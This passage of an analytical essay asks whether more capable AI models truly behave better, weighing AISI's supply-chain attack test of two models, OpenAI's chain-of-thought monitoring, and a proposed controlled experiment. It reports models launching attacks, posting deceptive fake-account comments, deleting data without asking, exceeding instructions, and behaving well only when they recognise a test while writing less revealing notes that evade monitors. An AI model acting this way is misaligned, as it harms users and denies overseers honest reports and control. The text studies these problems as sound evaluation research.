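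We would expect this from an agent that has learned to follow rules. Someone who cared about the people using the software wouldn't need a rule against sabotaging it. So even Astra's good results are better evidence of obedience than of benevolence, though for most practical purposes an obedient model is much better than a disobedient one.

### Willing or able

AISI's result doesn't necessarily mean that Astra has worse motives than Sol, because a model has to be able to complete an attack as well as be willing to attempt it:

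P(completes an attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Suppose Sol tries to attack in 63% of runs and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while Astra tries in 36.5% of runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Their attacks would then succeed in 6.3% and 29.2% of all runs, the same rates AISI found, even though Astra is much less willing to attack.

Astra is more capable than Sol. AISI later tested both on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Astra took control of its target in every completed run and Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

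But ability probably doesn't explain the whole result. AISI also found that Astra more often took various unsanctioned actions, such as using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Sol could surely write a misleading comment. It may have written fewer because it failed to work out how such a comment could help, which would again be a difference in planning, or because it was less inclined to deceive people.

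For safety, it hardly matters which factor is responsible. A model that is half as willing to attack but five times as likely to succeed will complete two and a half times as many attacks. People who expect more capable models to behave better are usually hoping for safety, but a real improvement in a model's motives might not make it safer.

### What else changes between models

When a company replaces one model with a more capable one, it also changes the training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to work at every stage, from choosing the pre-training data to grading the model's answers during reinforcement learning. It trained Astra on many examples of how to apply its written principles, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions. Without this work, Astra might have behaved worse than Sol.

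Myers and Everett think safety work like this explains most of the correlation between capability and good behavior in today's models, including the one Takemoto found. Their explanation is convincing for the improvement in conduct, because OpenAI trained Astra specifically not to cheat, but it is less obviously right for the Moral Machine. Companies have little reason to train models to choose between pedestrians, and Takemoto picked these dilemmas partly because developers were unlikely to have targeted them. He also found that once he accounted for a model's size, its release date didn't help predict its distance from people. If steadily improving safety training were responsible, newer models should have been closer to people than older ones of the same size.

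But 95% of the models he studied came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for an improvement to show up. Companies may also train their largest models most carefully, which would make some of the effect of safety training look like an effect of size. And Takemoto mostly left out base models, because they often give unreliable answers. His data therefore can't show whether larger models would match people better without post-training.

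Companies' tests can also make a new model look safer than it is if they are built from prompts that an older model failed. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 100 out of 1,000 prompts, independently of each other. If engineers build a test from the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one about 10. The new model will look ten times safer, although the two are equally safe.

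OpenAI acknowledges doing something like this. It built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says it expected older models to do poorly on prompts designed to get past their defences. The test based on the Hugging Face break-in also targets a known failure of earlier models. Engineers wrote at least two of the tests in the table after they finished training Astra, so those tests couldn't have been part of its training. But the engineers could still have chosen situations in which Sol did unusually badly.

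New tests can also make models look worse. In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behavior, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. It also found that general methods of getting past a model's safety rules now took hours to discover instead of minutes. Nine months later, it published the results of the supply-chain test, based on attacks that models had recently carried out. More capable models may have become more willing to do harm during those months, but AISI had also learned more about which behavior to test for.

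Test results are also misleading if companies don't release the models that do badly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. This was sensible, but if companies release only well-behaved models and raise their standards over time, the models the public sees will keep behaving better even if capability does nothing to improve their motives.

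### Models that notice the test

One of OpenAI's comparisons avoids most of these problems with test design. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to coding agents, and had both Sol and Astra produce the next turn in a simulated workspace. These were ordinary tasks that nobody had picked to make Sol look bad. An AI monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without asking.

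However, the monitor read each model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. Astra's notes are often shorter and less revealing, and OpenAI found that they made misbehavior harder to detect in most of its tests. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch Astra's misconduct as Sol's (34/73), the two models misbehaved equally often. A difference that large seems unlikely here, because deleting someone's files is visible without any notes, and Astra was easier than Sol to catch when a monitor saw only the models' actions. But some of the apparent improvement could come from Astra's notes revealing less.

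Models may also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Judging by its notes, Astra recognized a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, which used more artificial situations, the figure for Astra was 41.1%, or 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

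OpenAI tried to correct for this by leaving out every coding task in which either model had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This is reassuring up to a point, but a model can notice a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less than the other model does.

In AISI's test, the same awareness could have made Astra look worse. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. It may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. If so, the attack doesn't show that it would do the same to a system it believed was real. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly decided that real systems were simulated and then gone beyond their instructions. Because models can make this mistake,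 a model that is harmless only when it correctly distinguishes real systems from simulated ones isn't very safe.

Recognising tests is a skill, so it probably improves with capability. More capable models could therefore behave better on tests partly because they more often recognise that they are being tested. This would produce the correlation that the tendency claim predicts, even if their conduct outside tests did not improve.

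### A comparison that would isolate capability

To find out how capability alone affects behavior, researchers would have to vary capability while holding safety training constant. They could train models of different sizes on the same kind of text and make two versions of each, one without safety training and one with the same safety training at every size. They would then measure how often each version tried to cheat.

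The numbers below are invented. They describe two ways the experiment could turn out.

| How often the model tries to cheat | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If capability helps by itself** | | | |
| No safety training | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Same safety training | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| **If capability only helps safety training work** | | | |
| No safety training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
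| Same safety training | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The models with safety training behave identically in both cases, so someone who saw only those models couldn't tell the cases apart. Nearly all the models in Takemoto's studies and OpenAI's tests have had safety training. The difference would matter a lot if a company skipped that training. If capability helps by itself, the large model would still be the best behaved. If capability only helps safety training work, the large model would try to cheat as often as the small one and succeed more often.

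Even the second result would be good news for developers, because capable models would be easier to teach. But a model that learns good conduct quickly may also learn bad conduct quickly. Researchers could test this by adding a third version of each model, trained on the same harmful examples that cause emergent misalignment. If the large models became malicious more readily than the small ones, capability would be strengthening whatever the training taught, and we would have no reason to expect that to be good conduct.

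The models without safety training would still need to follow instructions, since base models often can't answer a question properly. Researchers would have to teach them to do tasks without teaching them to behave well, but the two overlap, because a model that learns to give people what they ask for also learns a little about respecting their wishes.

The experiment should also count attempts to cheat rather than successes. Better still, researchers could make cheating so easy that even the smallest model could do it, for example by leaving the answers in an unlocked file. Differences between the models would then much more closely reflect their willingness to cheat. Researchers should write the tests before training any models, so that nobody could design the tests around one model's failures. They should also publish the results for every model, including those that did badly.

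Takemoto considers controlled experiments of this kind impractical at the size of today's largest models. Testing a series of smaller models would be affordable and would give far better evidence about capability than comparing commercial products. But it might miss the most worrying change, which is that models capable enough to recognise a test might behave well during it and cheat only when they believe they are unobserved. Smaller models that can't recognise a test wouldn't show this pattern.
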